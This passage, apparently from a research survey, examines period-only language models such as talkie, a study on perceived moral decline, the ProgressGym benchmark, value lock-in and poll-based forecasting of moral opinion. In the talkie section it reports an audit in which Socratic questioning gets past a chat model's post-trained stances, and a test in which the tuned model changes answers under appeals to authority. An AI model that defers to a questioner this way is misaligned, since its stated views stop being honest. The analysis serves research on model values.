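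This gives a majority position but discards how the answers were split. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and spanking fell on both sides, and the researchers labelled them as two-sided, but each topic had only one reference answer. A researcher with access to the base model could preserve the split by comparing the probabilities it assigns to approving and disapproving words. The benchmark by Underwood and colleagues gives some reason to prefer this method, since period-only models outperformed other models on it only when scored on probabilities.

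### What talkie answered

In the published examples, talkie's answers describe the death penalty for murder as "justifiable" because no punishment could be too harsh for such a terrible crime. They also describe spanking a child who misbehaves as "justifiable", because it prevents him from doing worse. They describe marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful" because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". "Unsuccessful" is strictly a prediction, so the reader has to infer the moral disapproval. The answers from GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model used as the modern comparison, were the opposite of talkie's on ten of the twelve topics.

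Yakura and colleagues found that talkie's majority position matched the original poll result on five of the eight Gallup questions. The match is five of seven if abortion is left out because the 1962 poll asked about specific cases. This is weak support, since someone who tossed a coin for each of the eight questions would match at least five 36% of the time.

The polls also date from 1936 or later, so a mismatch could mean that talkie misrepresents its period or that opinion changed afterwards. If an undated prompt elicits an answer like one from 1860, the answer and the poll could be almost a century apart. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison provides evidence about the model's "voice" but doesn't test it against public opinion in 1930.

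It is also unclear which version of talkie gave these answers. One appendix describes the system in the experiment as instruction-tuned, while another says the historical model has no instruction tuning. Perhaps the base model wrote the fixed answers and the tuned version handled the conversations, but the paper doesn't explain this. The difference matters because post-training can change a model's values.

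### The illusion of moral decline

Yakura and colleagues mainly wanted to test whether an encounter with talkie would change what people today believe about the past. They chose the common belief that morality has declined. In *The illusion of moral decline*, Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023) gathered 177 survey questions that had asked Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether morality was changing. On 84% of the questions, most people answered that it had declined, and the proportion who thought so stayed about the same throughout the period. Surveys in 59 other countries gave a similar result.

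If morality had been falling all that time, people's reports of those around them should have become worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert therefore looked at 107 questions about present behaviour, such as whether others had treated the respondent with respect the day before. Pollsters had asked more than four million people these questions between 1965 and 2020, repeating each question at least once after ten or more years. The reports did not get worse. This is good evidence against a steep fall in everyday decency, but it assumes that people judged their contemporaries by a roughly constant standard. If people became quicker to call something disrespectful, unchanged reports could hide an improvement in behaviour.

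Their explanation combines two biases. People hear more about the bad things others do than the good, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. The illusion should weaken, disappear or reverse for the time before people were born, since they have no memories of it.

Yakura and colleagues recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5. Participants chatted briefly with their model and then predicted how it would complete four of the twelve sentences. They had up to three attempts at each sentence and received a score after every attempt. Before and after these tasks, they rated on a seven-point scale how much people value "being kind, honest, nice, and good" today, and how much people valued it 20 and 100 years ago.

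The measure of perceived decline is the rating for today minus the rating for the past. Someone who rates people today at 4 and people 100 years ago at 6 has a score of −2. If their rating of the past drops to 5 after the conversation, the score rises by 1 to −1.

| | Talkie | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of people 100 years ago, before and after | 5.49, then 4.66 | 5.54, then 5.39 |
| Average change in the 100-year score | +0.87 | +0.08 |
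| Participants who thought people valued morality less today than 100 years ago, before and after | 61.2%, then 40.5% | 53.8%, then 50.4% |

The groups differed by 0.79 points (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15). In the talkie group, the average score went from −0.80 to 0.07, so the perceived decline disappeared. This was mainly because participants had come to think less of the past, as their ratings of people today hardly changed.

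The first round of ratings roughly fits Mastroianni and Gilbert's explanation. The oldest participant was 83, so none of them was alive 100 years ago. In both groups, the average rating was slightly lower for people 100 years ago than for people 20 years ago (5.49 against 5.62 in the talkie group). On average, participants placed the whole decline they perceived within the last two decades.

It's less clear that the conversations made anyone's beliefs more accurate. The questions were about kindness and honesty, but the topics were mostly sex, race, punishment and women's roles, where attitudes have changed a lot. Participants in the talkie group also tended to ask it about women, race and homosexuality. A person can learn that people in 1930 disapproved of interracial marriage and still know little about how honest those people were with their neighbours. Ratings for 20 years ago also fell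 more in the talkie group, although talkie has no information about 2006. The researchers suggest that people who lowered their rating for 1930 adjusted the years in between to match.

Participants who talked to talkie were more likely to report that the conversation had changed how they saw the past and present, but the groups did not clearly differ in whether they reported reconsidering their own values. Participants gave their final ratings minutes after the conversation, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

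### What the experiment can and can't establish

Yakura and colleagues set out four requirements for experiments of this kind. Their own study meets some better than others.

| Requirement | What it asks | How far the study meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Historical grounding | What text is the model based on, and does outside evidence support its answers? | Partly. Talkie's developers describe the corpus, but the outside check is a match with five of eight later polls. |
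| Temporal integrity | Is the whole system free of later information, including its post-training and filters? | Doubtful. Talkie knows some events after 1930, and the paper reports no leak test of the finished system. |
| Interaction specification | What did participants encounter, and how much of it did the researchers fix in advance? | Mostly. The sentences and reference answers were fixed, but the conversations were live. |
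| Comparative attribution | What differed between the two groups besides the cutoff date? | Not for the date alone. The models also differ in size, style and ability. |

The selection of topics and answers increased the contrast between the models. GPT-5.5 declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial answers, so the researchers made it choose between two sides. The General Social Survey topics were ones on which opinion had changed a lot. The result is a fair test of whether encountering very different moral views affects people, but it overstates how much two periods disagree on moral questions in general.

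Participants also knew that one AI was historical, and some may have lowered their ratings because they guessed what the study was about. Yakura and colleagues claim only that the intervention as a whole had an effect, and they recommend repeating the study with talkie's modern twin as the comparison. Random assignment supports their claim about living people quite well, but it adds no evidence about what people believed in 1930. They say explicitly that talkie should not count as a person sampled from that population.

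### Later values without later facts

A model's moral judgements can reflect later standards even if it has no information about events after 1930. Claude judged talkie's answers during post-training, so talkie could have learned, for example, to be even-handed about whether a wife should obey her husband. Testing its knowledge of later events would not reveal this.

Luo and colleagues argue that neither removing explicit references to later facts nor asking a modern model to imitate an old style is enough. Post-training on old books can also shift values, but in another direction. Talkie's first round of post-training used etiquette manuals, including one from 1859, and Res Obscura attributes the chat version's late-Victorian manner to these manuals. Talkie's answers could therefore be too modern on some questions and too Victorian on others.

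Research on modern models shows that post-training changes their values. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, measured the values of one open model at successive stages. Safety-related values became stronger while the model learned from example answers, then weaker while it learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The researchers could predict the changes in the second stage fairly well from the training data alone (rank correlation 0.74). Talkie went through both kinds of training, so its developers could use the same method to estimate how Claude's preferences changed it.

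*Timeo Danaos* (2026), an independent researcher's audit posted on the repository Zenodo in May, argues that this kind of contamination has already happened. It reports two tests of talkie's chat version on the relationship between the Catholic Church and liberal democracy. In 1864, Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that the papacy should come to terms with liberalism, and the Church formally endorsed religious freedom only at the Second Vatican Council, in 1965. According to the audit, talkie's answers apply that council's standards, which could not have come from text written before 1931. The audit attributes these standards to post-training and reports that Socratic questioning could bypass them.

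The suspicion is reasonable, but two tests by one person on one subject can't show a general pattern. Some Catholics defended democracy well before 1931, so a favourable view of Catholicism and democracy need not be modern. In 1927, for example, Al Smith, the governor of New York, argued in a widely read article that his faith was compatible with the American constitution. Even if talkie's answers do reflect a 1960s view, it could come from later documents accidentally included in the pretraining corpus, which already account for talkie's information about the United Nations. Both tests used the tuned version, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

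Talkie's changed answers under questioning are also ambiguous. The audit treats the questioning as a way to get past the model's conditioning, but a chat model may simply be deferring to the questioner. *Talkie May 1 Retrospective*, by the blogger bigsnarfdude, describes a small test of how far models defer to authority, in which three models answered 30 multiple-choice questions with Victorian settings.

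The tuned version of talkie changed its answer on 11 of the questions when the prompt appealed to a committee's authority, compared with 4 for the base version and 2 for the modern twin. The numbers are small and the questions weren't about moral values, but the results suggest that post-training made talkie easier to sway. A view it expresses after a long argument may therefore reflect the questioner's opinion rather than the period's.

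### Comparing versions and cutoffs

The direct way to check for contamination is to give the base and tuned versions the same moral questions, written as unfinished sentences that both can complete. If the base version condemned married women's paid work in most of its answers and the tuned version approved of it, post-training would be the likely cause. If both approved, the cause would have to be the corpus or the wording of the prompt. Giving the same questions to the modern twin would show how much of the difference between talkie and a modern model comes from the old text.

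Comparing models with different training cutoffs could reveal moral change over time. daily.dev lists five cutoffs for the Ranke-4B family: 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. According to SourcePulse's *history-llms*, the developers aim to interfere as little as possible with the normative judgements the models acquire in pretraining. If every model in a family goes through the same post-training, differences between their answers should be more trustworthy than any single answer.

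They still wouldn't be exact. Suppose the untuned model with the 1913 cutoff approves of married women's paid work in 20% of its answers, the one with the 1946 cutoff approves in 30%, and post-training moves both figures halfway towards a modern 80%. The tuned models would then approve in 50% and 55%. The direction of change would be right, but its size would be halved and both levels would be far too high. The 1946 model's training data also includes all the text from before 1913, so even the untuned models would probably understate how much printed opinion had changed.

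As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published either comparison for moral judgements. The bigsnarfdude test comes closest. It used the right three models, but its questions were about deference. Talkie's base version, its tuned version and its modern twin are all available, so the first comparison would need little more than a good set of questions and enough repeated answers to measure the split.

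## ProgressGym: a benchmark for learning and predicting moral change

AI companies train their models partly on what people approve of now. If people now are wrong about something, the models learn the mistake and may pass it on to their users. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *ProgressGym* that this could lead to value lock-in, where one period's values become so entrenched that they are hard or impossible to correct later. If a company in 1800 had trained a chatbot on the moral judgements of respectable Virginians, and people had used it to teach their children and draft their laws, abolitionists would have found it harder to persuade them that slavery was wrong.

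The researchers, most at Peking University, propose progress alignment, which means training AI systems on how human values change over time and not only on present preferences. Their toolkit for trying this out, ProgressGym, contains nine centuries of text, language models that stand in for the people of each century, and three tasks on which anyone can test a training method. In the slides for PKU-Alignment's *ProgressGym* talk, the team compares it with OpenAI Gym, which gave researchers a common set of environments for testing programs that learn by trial and error.

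There is some evidence that language models can influence people's views. Qiu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model changed their own views. But lock-in also requires the influence to last and to feed back into later models through the text and ratings that people produce, which is much harder to demonstrate.

### Nine centuries of text

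The corpus combines four existing collections and contains 38 GB of text from 1221 to 2022.

| Source | Documents | Years | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile of Law (legal and government documents) | 1,752,484 | 1710–2022 | 68.6% |
| Early English Books Online | 60,221 | 1473–1865 | 18.0% |
| Internet Archive (Library of Congress uploads) | 13,319 | 1770–2010 | 10.8% |
| Project Gutenberg | 3,130 | 1221–2011 | 2.5% |

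More than two thirds of the text is therefore legal or governmental. All the text for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries comes from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, because nothing else in the corpus is that old. Some of those texts aren't in medieval English. The sample the researchers print for 1269 is *The Lady Poverty*, an allegory about Saint Francis, in an English translation from around 1900.

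The mix of sources also changes abruptly, because Early English Books Online mostly ends in 1700 and the legal documents begin in 1710. To look for trends, the researchers had GPT-4 rate a random sample of passages for five values, including religion and democracy, and trained a program to extend the ratings to the whole corpus. Ratings for religion peak in the sixteenth century and drop sharply after the seventeenth. The researchers connect the peak with the Reformation and the drop with the Enlightenment, which is plausible, but the drop also comes just when court and government papers replace books and sermons. It could therefore be the same kind of false trend that a changing mix of tracts and novels can produce. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that shifts in the sources may bias their results and suggest reweighting to correct for them.

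ProgressGym cleaned its text before training any models. Simple rules removed about 15% of the characters, mostly stray symbols and descriptions of the files. Mistral-7B, a small modern language model, then processed the rest in chunks, with instructions to fix scanning errors, remove modern editors' notes, and translate old English and foreign languages into modern English.

The translation makes the text easier to learn from, but the moral vocabulary then comes from a modern model. It also introduces errors. A sample from 1491 begins "When one of the lucky ones shall die", which makes little sense in a guide to caring for the dying. The original probably had "any of likelihood", meaning anyone who is likely to die. This mistake is harmless, but a similar one in a passage about duty or chastity could change the passage's moral view, and the 38 GB of text is too much to check by hand.

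### Models that stand in for the people of each century

The researchers started with the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. For each of nine centuries, they trained both further on that century's text. They then taught the resulting models to answer questions, using about 3,000 examples that GPT-4 had judged to be free of moral opinions and references to any particular time. Counting the models from before and after this last step, there are 36 in all.

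To compare the models' values, they gave them a questionnaire. They took 1,868 questions from existing sets of moral dilemmas and surveys and expanded them to 5,104 by rewording them and generating new scenarios. The answers produce 19 scores in four groups:

- five for basic moral rules, such as "Do not kill" and "Do not cause pain"
- five for social rules, such as "Do not deceive" and "Do your duty"
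- five for the moral foundations
- four for worldviews, which the researchers call traditional, modern, post-modern and integrated

A score depends on the probability the model assigns to the answer that favours the rule or value, averaged over several wordings of each question. GPT-4 screened out questions that required knowledge of a particular time, though not very strictly. One published example is about a university student who has missed a graded assignment.

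### An agent that watches values change

ProgressGym treats moral change as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model of an agent, here the AI system, that acts in a world it can't see directly. The hidden part of the world is the state of human values, *s*. At each step *n*, the AI takes an action *a* and receives an observation *ω*, and human values then move to a new state:

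*s*ₙ₊₁ ~ *T*( · | *s*ₙ, *a*ₙ)

*ω*ₙ₊₁ ~ *O*( · | *s*ₙ₊₁, *a*ₙ₊₁).

The sign ~ means "drawn at random from". *T* gives the probability of each new state, and *O* gives the probability of each observation. A utility function *U* scores the whole sequence.

In practice, each step is a century and the state is that century's historical model. The AI's action is to ask the historical model a question, and the observation is the reply. The AI can't see the 19 scores, so it has to infer people's values from their preferences, as a company does when it asks people to compare a chatbot's answers.

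The three tasks differ in what the AI has to do and in whether it can influence history. In the formulas below, *ŝ*ₙ is the historical model for century *n*, *θ*ₙ is the AI after training at that step, and φ maps a model to its list of 19 scores. The function sim is the cosine similarity between two such lists.

In the first task, called PG-Follow, the AI should match the values of the current century:

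*U* = Σₙ sim(φ(*ŝ*ₙ), φ(*θ*ₙ)).

The second task, PG-Predict, rewards the AI for also resembling later centuries:

*U* = Σₙ Σₘ max_{k ≥ m} sim(φ(*ŝ*ₖ), φ(*θ*ₙ)).

For each century, the program takes the AI's highest similarity to that century or any later one, then adds up these maximums. Suppose there are only three centuries, and an AI's similarities to them, from earliest to latest, are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. The maximum is 0.9 from the first century onwards, 0.8 from the second and 0.8 from the third, for a total of 2.5. If the similarities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 instead, all three maximums would be 0.9 and the total would be 2.7. An AI therefore scores higher for resembling a later century, whether or not that century's values are better.

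In the third task, PG-Coevolve, the AI influences people as well as learning from them. The program keeps a simulated population, which is another language model. For each century, it first fine-tunes this population on the answers of the next century's historical model, to imitate the ordinary course of history. It then fine-tunes the population on the AI's answers, to imitate the AI's influence. The formula is the same as for prediction, except that it scores the simulated people and not the AI:

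*U* = Σₙ Σₘ max_{k ≥ m} sim(φ(*ŝ*ₖ), φ(*s*ₙ)).

An AI that keeps people at an earlier century's values should get a low score on this task. The paper and the software documentation describe the task differently. In the paper's pseudocode, the AI learns from the real historical models, so its influence on the simulated people never affects what it learns. In the software documentation, PKU-Alignment's *Judge*, the simulated people answer the AI's questions, which completes the feedback loop that value lock-in depends on.

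### Lifelong and extrapolative training

Qiu and colleagues tested two standard ways of training a model on preferences, which are recorded as pairs of answers with the better one labeled. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no reward model, as AgileRL's *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* explains. It adjusts the language model directly so that preferred answers become more probable than rejected ones. In ProgressGym, the preferences come from the historical models.

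Lifelong training repeats one of these methods in every century, using that century's preferences. The iterative version continues from the previous century's model, while the independent version starts from the original model each time. On the prediction task, lifelong training serves as a persistence baseline that any forecasting method has to beat, since it predicts no change.

Extrapolative training is meant to outperform it. For each question, it records each century's preference as +1 for one answer and −1 for the other, extends the sequence into the future, and trains the AI on the predicted preferences. Its two settings are *K*, the number of centuries to look ahead, and *M*, the order of the extrapolation, which determines the type of curve.

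Suppose the question is whether a servant may leave a cruel master before the contract ends. The models for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries output −1 (no), and the model for the nineteenth outputs +1 (yes). A straight line through the last two answers rises by 2 per century, so it gives +3 for the twentieth. A quadratic curve through all three answers has changes that grow by 2 each century. The changes so far were 0 and +2, so the next two are +4 and +6, which gives +5 for the twentieth century and +11 for the twenty-first.

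The only possible answers are yes and no, so the program treats the size of the number as the strength of the preference. It puts three copies of the question into the training data for +3, and never more than five copies for any number. Extrapolation therefore gives a question on which people have just changed their minds as much weight as several questions on which they always agreed.

*M* means different things in the researchers' definition and their theorem. The definition requires ∇ᴹ*ω* = 0, where ∇*ω*ₙ is the difference *ω*ₙ − *ω*ₙ₋₁, ∇² is the difference between successive differences, and so on. This gives a polynomial of degree *M* − 1, so *M* = 1 means no change from one century to the next and *M* = 2 gives a straight line. The theorem instead uses a polynomial of degree *M* through the last *M* + 1 centuries, so *M* = 1 gives a straight line and *M* = 2 gives a quadratic.

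The theorem's version is probably the intended one, because a footnote treats lifelong training as the case *M* = 0. But if the code follows the definition, the first-order method is identical to lifelong training. The scores can't rule this out, since with DPO the two methods differ by less than 2% on every task.

According to the theorem, training on the extrapolated answers is equivalent to extrapolating the training objective. With DPO, this is only approximately true, and only near the start of training. The proof requires an objective that changes sign when the two answers are swapped, but DPO's loss is always positive.

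A yes-or-no history over three centuries has only eight possible forms, so every forecast is easy to work out. The table shows the four that end in +1. Reversing the signs gives the other four.

| Last three answers, oldest first | Straight line, one century ahead | Quadratic, one century ahead | Quadratic, two centuries ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1, −1, +1 | +3 | +5 | +11 |
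| +1, −1, +1 | +3 | +7 | +17 |
| −1, +1, +1 | +1 | −1 | −5 |

The straight line never forecasts a different answer from the current one; it only changes how much weight the question gets. In the last row, the quadratic forecasts a return to the old answer. If people switched from no to yes and have kept to yes for a century since, the curve bends back towards no. For a single question, then, neither method can forecast a new moral view before people adopt it. Either might still do so indirectly, if heavy training on one question changes the AI's answers to related ones.

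This limitation comes partly from recording preferences as +1 or −1. Suppose the probability that a historical model outputs "yes" rises from 10% to 30% to 45% over three centuries. A line through the last two probabilities would reach 60% in the next century and correctly suggest that the majority answer is about to change. But the recorded answers are −1, −1 and −1, so the method finds no trend.

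### The results

The published experiments cover *K* = 1 with *M* = 1, and *K* = 2 with *M* = 2. The researchers give the maximum scores as 8 for following and 45 each for prediction and coevolution.

| Training method | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO | Coevolve, RLHF | Coevolve, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, iterative | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 | Not run | Not run |
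| Lifelong, independent | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 | 38.6 | 36.7 |
| First-order, iterative | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 | Not run | Not run |
| First-order, independent | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 | Failed | 36.5 |
| Second-order, iterative | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 | Not run | Not run |
| Second-order, independent | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 | Failed | 39.0 |

With DPO, lifelong training, which follows the present instead of extrapolating, predicted the future best. It scored 31.7, and no extrapolative method scored above 31.3. Because the lead is only about 1%, it is safe to conclude that extrapolation didn't help, but not that it did harm.

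With RLHF, second-order extrapolation came first on prediction with 29.5, well ahead of lifelong training, but even the worst DPO result was higher. Repeated RLHF training also sometimes damaged a model so badly that it could no longer follow instructions, and the program then gave it zero for that round. A normal round of the follow task scores roughly 0.85 points, so a total of 0.6 over eight rounds means that nearly all of them failed. Qiu and colleagues attribute the success of second-order extrapolation on the follow task to its stability. The method may have done well simply because it broke fewer models, which has little to do with forecasting morals.

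The best result for extrapolation is on coevolution, where the second-order method with DPO scored 39.0 and lifelong training scored 36.7. The 2.3-point gap could be real, but the researchers report no error bars, and lifelong training with RLHF reached 38.6.

It is also doubtful whether the prediction task measures prediction. In all six DPO rows, the unrounded prediction score is between 4.50 and 4.57 times the follow score. A nearly constant ratio would arise if each AI were about equally similar to every century. If the prediction task had eight rounds, as the follow task does, and each round counted only the current century and later ones, the prediction score would have 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 terms and the follow score 8, giving a ratio of 4.5.

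If that is how the program worked, the real maximum was 36, not 45, and the best DPO method had an average similarity of 0.88 on both tasks. The published formula doesn't settle which maximum is right, because taken literally it has at least 64 terms. Whatever the correct maximum, a method's score for matching the present almost determines its score for matching the future, at least with DPO.

Even 0.88 is less impressive than it seems, because random lists can also score high. Cosine similarity can't fall below 0 when neither list has negative numbers. If all 19 scores are nonnegative, as probabilities are, two random lists have an average similarity of about 0.75, so eight random lists would get around 6 of the 8 points for following. The results table also omits the simplest comparison, a model with no new training, so readers can't tell how much of any score came from learning about moral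 change.

The researchers call their results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive" and offer three hypotheses for others to test, such as that DPO works better than RLHF for this purpose. Limited resources led them to run every experiment with the smaller, 8-billion-parameter models. They suggest that the poor performance of first-order extrapolation hints at the complexity of moral progress. The results give little support for this, given the small gaps with DPO, the breakdowns with RLHF and the uncertainty about what "first-order" means.

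### How historical the historical models are

The bigger problem is that the 36 models may not represent past values. Unlike models trained only on period text, they began as modern models, and the published sample answers suggest that they still draw on modern text. When asked about the relation between God and the king, the large thirteenth-century model generates, "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". A modern encyclopedia describes other people's beliefs this way, but a thirteenth-century cleric would more likely have stated it as a fact about his own king.

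On the questionnaire's moral foundations section, the similarity between models is high for every pair of centuries, including the thirteenth and the twenty-first. On worldviews, it mostly declines as the centuries get further apart. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some basic aspects of morality have been relatively stable throughout history. That may be true, since hardly any society has approved of betraying friends. But the models would also give similar answers if they had all inherited them from Llama 3, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. The moral foundations include authority and purity, on which one would expect people from the thirteenth and twenty-first centuries to disagree a good deal.

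The researchers trained a second set of models, hoping to capture historical values better, and compared them with an ordinary version of Llama 3. They still concede a "limited ability of the human proxy models to reflect historical value trends".

This affects the prediction task in two ways. First, if the centuries hardly differ, there is little change to predict. Second, the AI under test starts as a copy of the first historical model, which was Llama 3 before its extra training. It is supposed to predict twenty-first-century values from thirteenth-century ones, but it has already learned from twenty-first-century text. It could therefore score well by recalling modern values instead of extrapolating from earlier ones.

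Replacing the historical models with period-only ones would fix this but would be difficult. The available English families of such models begin with cutoffs around 1900, and there is too little text from before 1500 to train a capable model from scratch. A benchmark that covers a shorter span, in steps of ten or twenty years instead of a century, seems more realistic. It would also give more than nine data points, although they would still come from a single history. Qiu and colleagues note that having only one history is an obstacle to using more powerful learning methods, which would need realistic synthetic histories to train on.

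The nine centuries of text are also 99.94% English, so they provide little evidence about moral change in other cultures. The researchers name this as a main limitation and note that adding them would create a statistical problem of its own, since each culture may follow a different course.

### New moral concepts

Extrapolation can only extend quantities that someone has already measured, but many moral changes involve a new concept. For example, Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" in 1944. A questionnaire from 1800 could have included questions about killing in war or cruelty towards foreigners, but not about genocide as a distinct crime, so extrapolating from the answers could not have predicted that concept.

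Modern researchers chose ProgressGym's 19 scores and all its questions in advance, and the thirteenth-century model gets the same questionnaire as the twenty-first-century one. This makes the centuries comparable, but the benchmark doesn't test whether an AI can work out what to ask, which is the hardest part of moral foresight. Qiu and colleagues call the emergence of new concepts a "foundational challenge" for learning from data, and suspect that such concepts have been a main force behind moral progress.

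The team suggests having AI systems help with moral philosophy instead. The slides contrast the data-driven route with a "reflection-driven" one, such as coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to align AI with what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Reasoning could in principle produce a concept that no earlier text contains, but the result is harder to test because there is no historical record to compare it with. The team hopes to combine the two routes, but ProgressGym implements only the data-driven one.

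### Work since 2024

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which ProgressGym's project lead co-wrote, turns the worry about value lock-in into a mathematical model. It defines lock-in as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief and uses the loss of diversity in a group as an observable sign of it. In the model, people and an AI try to estimate some quantity, and they update their beliefs on the evidence and on one another's opinions. The outcome depends on

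(*N* − 1) *λ*₁*λ*₂,

where *N* is the number of agents and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ measure how much people trust the AI and the AI trusts people. In simulations where this product was 0.9, the group's belief converged towards the truth. At 1.0 it still tended towards the truth, but the group became overconfident. At 1.1, all 15 simulated groups settled on a false belief.

Roughly, a person's view influences the AI, the AI passes it on to everyone else, and it comes back looking like independent confirmation. This feedback fades below the threshold and grows above it. With 101 agents, a trust of 0.1 in each direction is exactly at the threshold, since 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. With a million users, a trust of 0.001 in each direction would be enough. Taken literally, the model would make lock-in almost unavoidable for any popular chatbot, which suggests that it leaves out something important. People also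 talk to one another, run into facts, and use more than one AI system.

The paper also reports sudden, sustained drops in diversity in real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out. The hypothesis predicts such drops, but they may also occur because a new version attracts different users or changes what people use it for. The mathematical model is about beliefs with a true answer, so applying it to moral values assumes either that moral questions have true answers or that a loss of diversity is bad in itself.

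ProgressGym hasn't developed much further as a benchmark. The project lead described it in a Manifund funding proposal as still at an early stage, and as part of a search for a training method that, given enough computing power, would "converge upon perfect moral progress". The *ProgressGym* (2024) page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the data and models for download, but lists parts of the leaderboard as under construction. According to PKU-Alignment's *Quickstart* guide, the software can run all three tasks with the 70-billion-parameter models, though no results from such a run seem to be public. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no direct successor that repeats the tasks with better historical models.

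## How well moral trends can be forecast

ProgressGym's scores do not show whether anyone can forecast moral change, because its models had already trained on text from the centuries they were supposed to predict. Opinion polls allow a cleaner test. They go back only about ninety years, but they record what a sample of ordinary people thought on a known date, and pollsters have repeated many of their moral questions for decades. An accurate forecast does not mean the change would be good, since someone could correctly predict that support for torture will rise.

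### What a fair test requires

A fair test forecasts opinion at a later date using only evidence that existed at a fixed earlier date. It then compares the forecast's error with that of the persistence baseline, which predicts no change. The same restriction applies to the choice of questions and method. Anyone who decides today which questions a person in 1968 would have tried to forecast, or which curve that person would have drawn, is already using knowledge of what happened later.

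A common measure is the mean squared error, the average of (forecast − outcome)² over all the questions. The improvement on the baseline is then

1 − (error of the method) / (error of the baseline).

If a method misses three questions by 2, 4 and 6 points and the baseline misses them by 3, 6 and 7, the squared errors total 56 and 94. The method has removed 1 − 56/94, or about 40%, of the baseline's squared error. A negative result means that predicting no change would have been more accurate.

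The baseline is harder to beat than it sounds because much of the change measured over a year or two can be noise. Most moral opinions move slowly, and a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

### Two American polling series

Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) reports that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 20% did in 1968. Suppose a forecaster in 1968 has only these two figures. A straight line through them rises by 1.6 percentage points a year. An S-curve instead assumes that the odds (the ratio of people who approve to everyone else) grow by a constant factor each decade. From 1958 to 1968 the odds went from 4:96 to 20:80, a factor of six.

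| Year | Gallup's result | No change | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 36% | 20% | 36% | 60% |
| 1997 | 64% | 20% | 66% | 98% |
| 2013 | 87% | 20% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 2021 | 94% | 20% | 105% | Almost 100% |

Both curves easily beat the baseline. The line was much more accurate than the S-curve for most of the period, and the S-curve was 34 points too high in 1997. The S-curve did better at the end, coming within six points of the final figure while the line reached an impossible 105%, and this is the usual argument for S-curves. But the S-curve is very sensitive to the first reading. If Gallup had found 5% in 1958, the S-curve would have given 54% for 1978 instead of 60%.

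Extrapolation works much less well for support for the death penalty. Gallup found that 59% of Americans were in favour in 1936 and 42% in 1966. A straight line through those two points gives 26% for 1994, and an S-curve gives 28%. The actual figure was 80%. The straight line missed by 54 points, compared with 38 for a prediction of no change since 1966.

The forecast depends heavily on the last year of data used. A line from 1936 to 1953, when support was 68%, gives 90% for 1994, which is slightly closer to the actual figure than the baseline is. A line from 1936 to the low point in 1966 gives 26% for 1994. Extending the data by one year, to 1967, when support was back at 54%, raises that forecast to 50%.

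A straight-line forecast made in 1994 would have done no better. It would have extended the rise in death penalty support since 1966 past 100% before 2009. Support fell instead, and *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level* (Jones, 2026) reports it at 49%, the first reading below half since 1971. *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution* (Miller, 2026) notes that Gallup took this poll after a failed execution in Tennessee. The drop from the previous year was only three points, so it could be a temporary reaction or sampling error, but the decline since 1994 is not in doubt.

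Younger people gradually replace older ones, but forecasters can use a difference between generations only after it appears. In Gallup polls from 2020 to 2024, fewer than half of people born after 1980 favoured the death penalty, compared with about six in ten older adults. Two decades earlier, every generation was within three points of the national average, so a forecaster at that time couldn't have used this gap.

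### Why famous successes mislead

Gallup describes the change in opinion on interracial marriage as one of the largest in its history. People cite it for that reason, but being selected for its size also makes it a poor guide to how predictable moral opinion is. Suppose opinion on 100 questions moved up or down at random in each of five decades. About three questions would still rise in all five decades, since 100/2⁵ is roughly 3, and another three would fall in all five. A history of moral change based on those six would show steady trends that seemed easy to predict, even though each change was random.

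Pollsters add to the problem because they tend to keep asking about issues people are arguing over and drop issues that are no longer disputed. A fair test of forecasts therefore needs questions that someone chose without knowing the answers, including dull ones.

### Forecasting from the arguments people use

Pontus Strimling and three colleagues in Stockholm have made the strongest case that moral opinion is predictable. Their moral argument theory, which builds on Moral Foundations Theory, holds that arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to nearly everyone, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity matter mostly to conservatives. If people occasionally change their minds after hearing a kind of argument that matters to them, the side with better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty should slowly gain supporters. The researchers say this side has the "argument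 advantage".

A 2019 study compared an early version of the theory, which used only harm and fairness, with more than 40 years of American polling on 74 issues. People in an online survey judged which kinds of argument applied to each side. Positions more strongly linked to harm and fairness arguments gained support faster, among both liberals and conservatives. Stockholm University gives gay rights as an example of fast change, because the arguments in favour appeal to fairness and those against to authority and purity. On euthanasia, both sides have powerful arguments and opinion has moved more slowly. A 2023 study from the same group, *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, found a correlation of 0.79 between argument advantage and opinion trend across 35 policies.

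Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, set out the mechanism as a model. Let *l* and *c* be the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the advantaged opinion, and *p* its share in the whole population. At each step,

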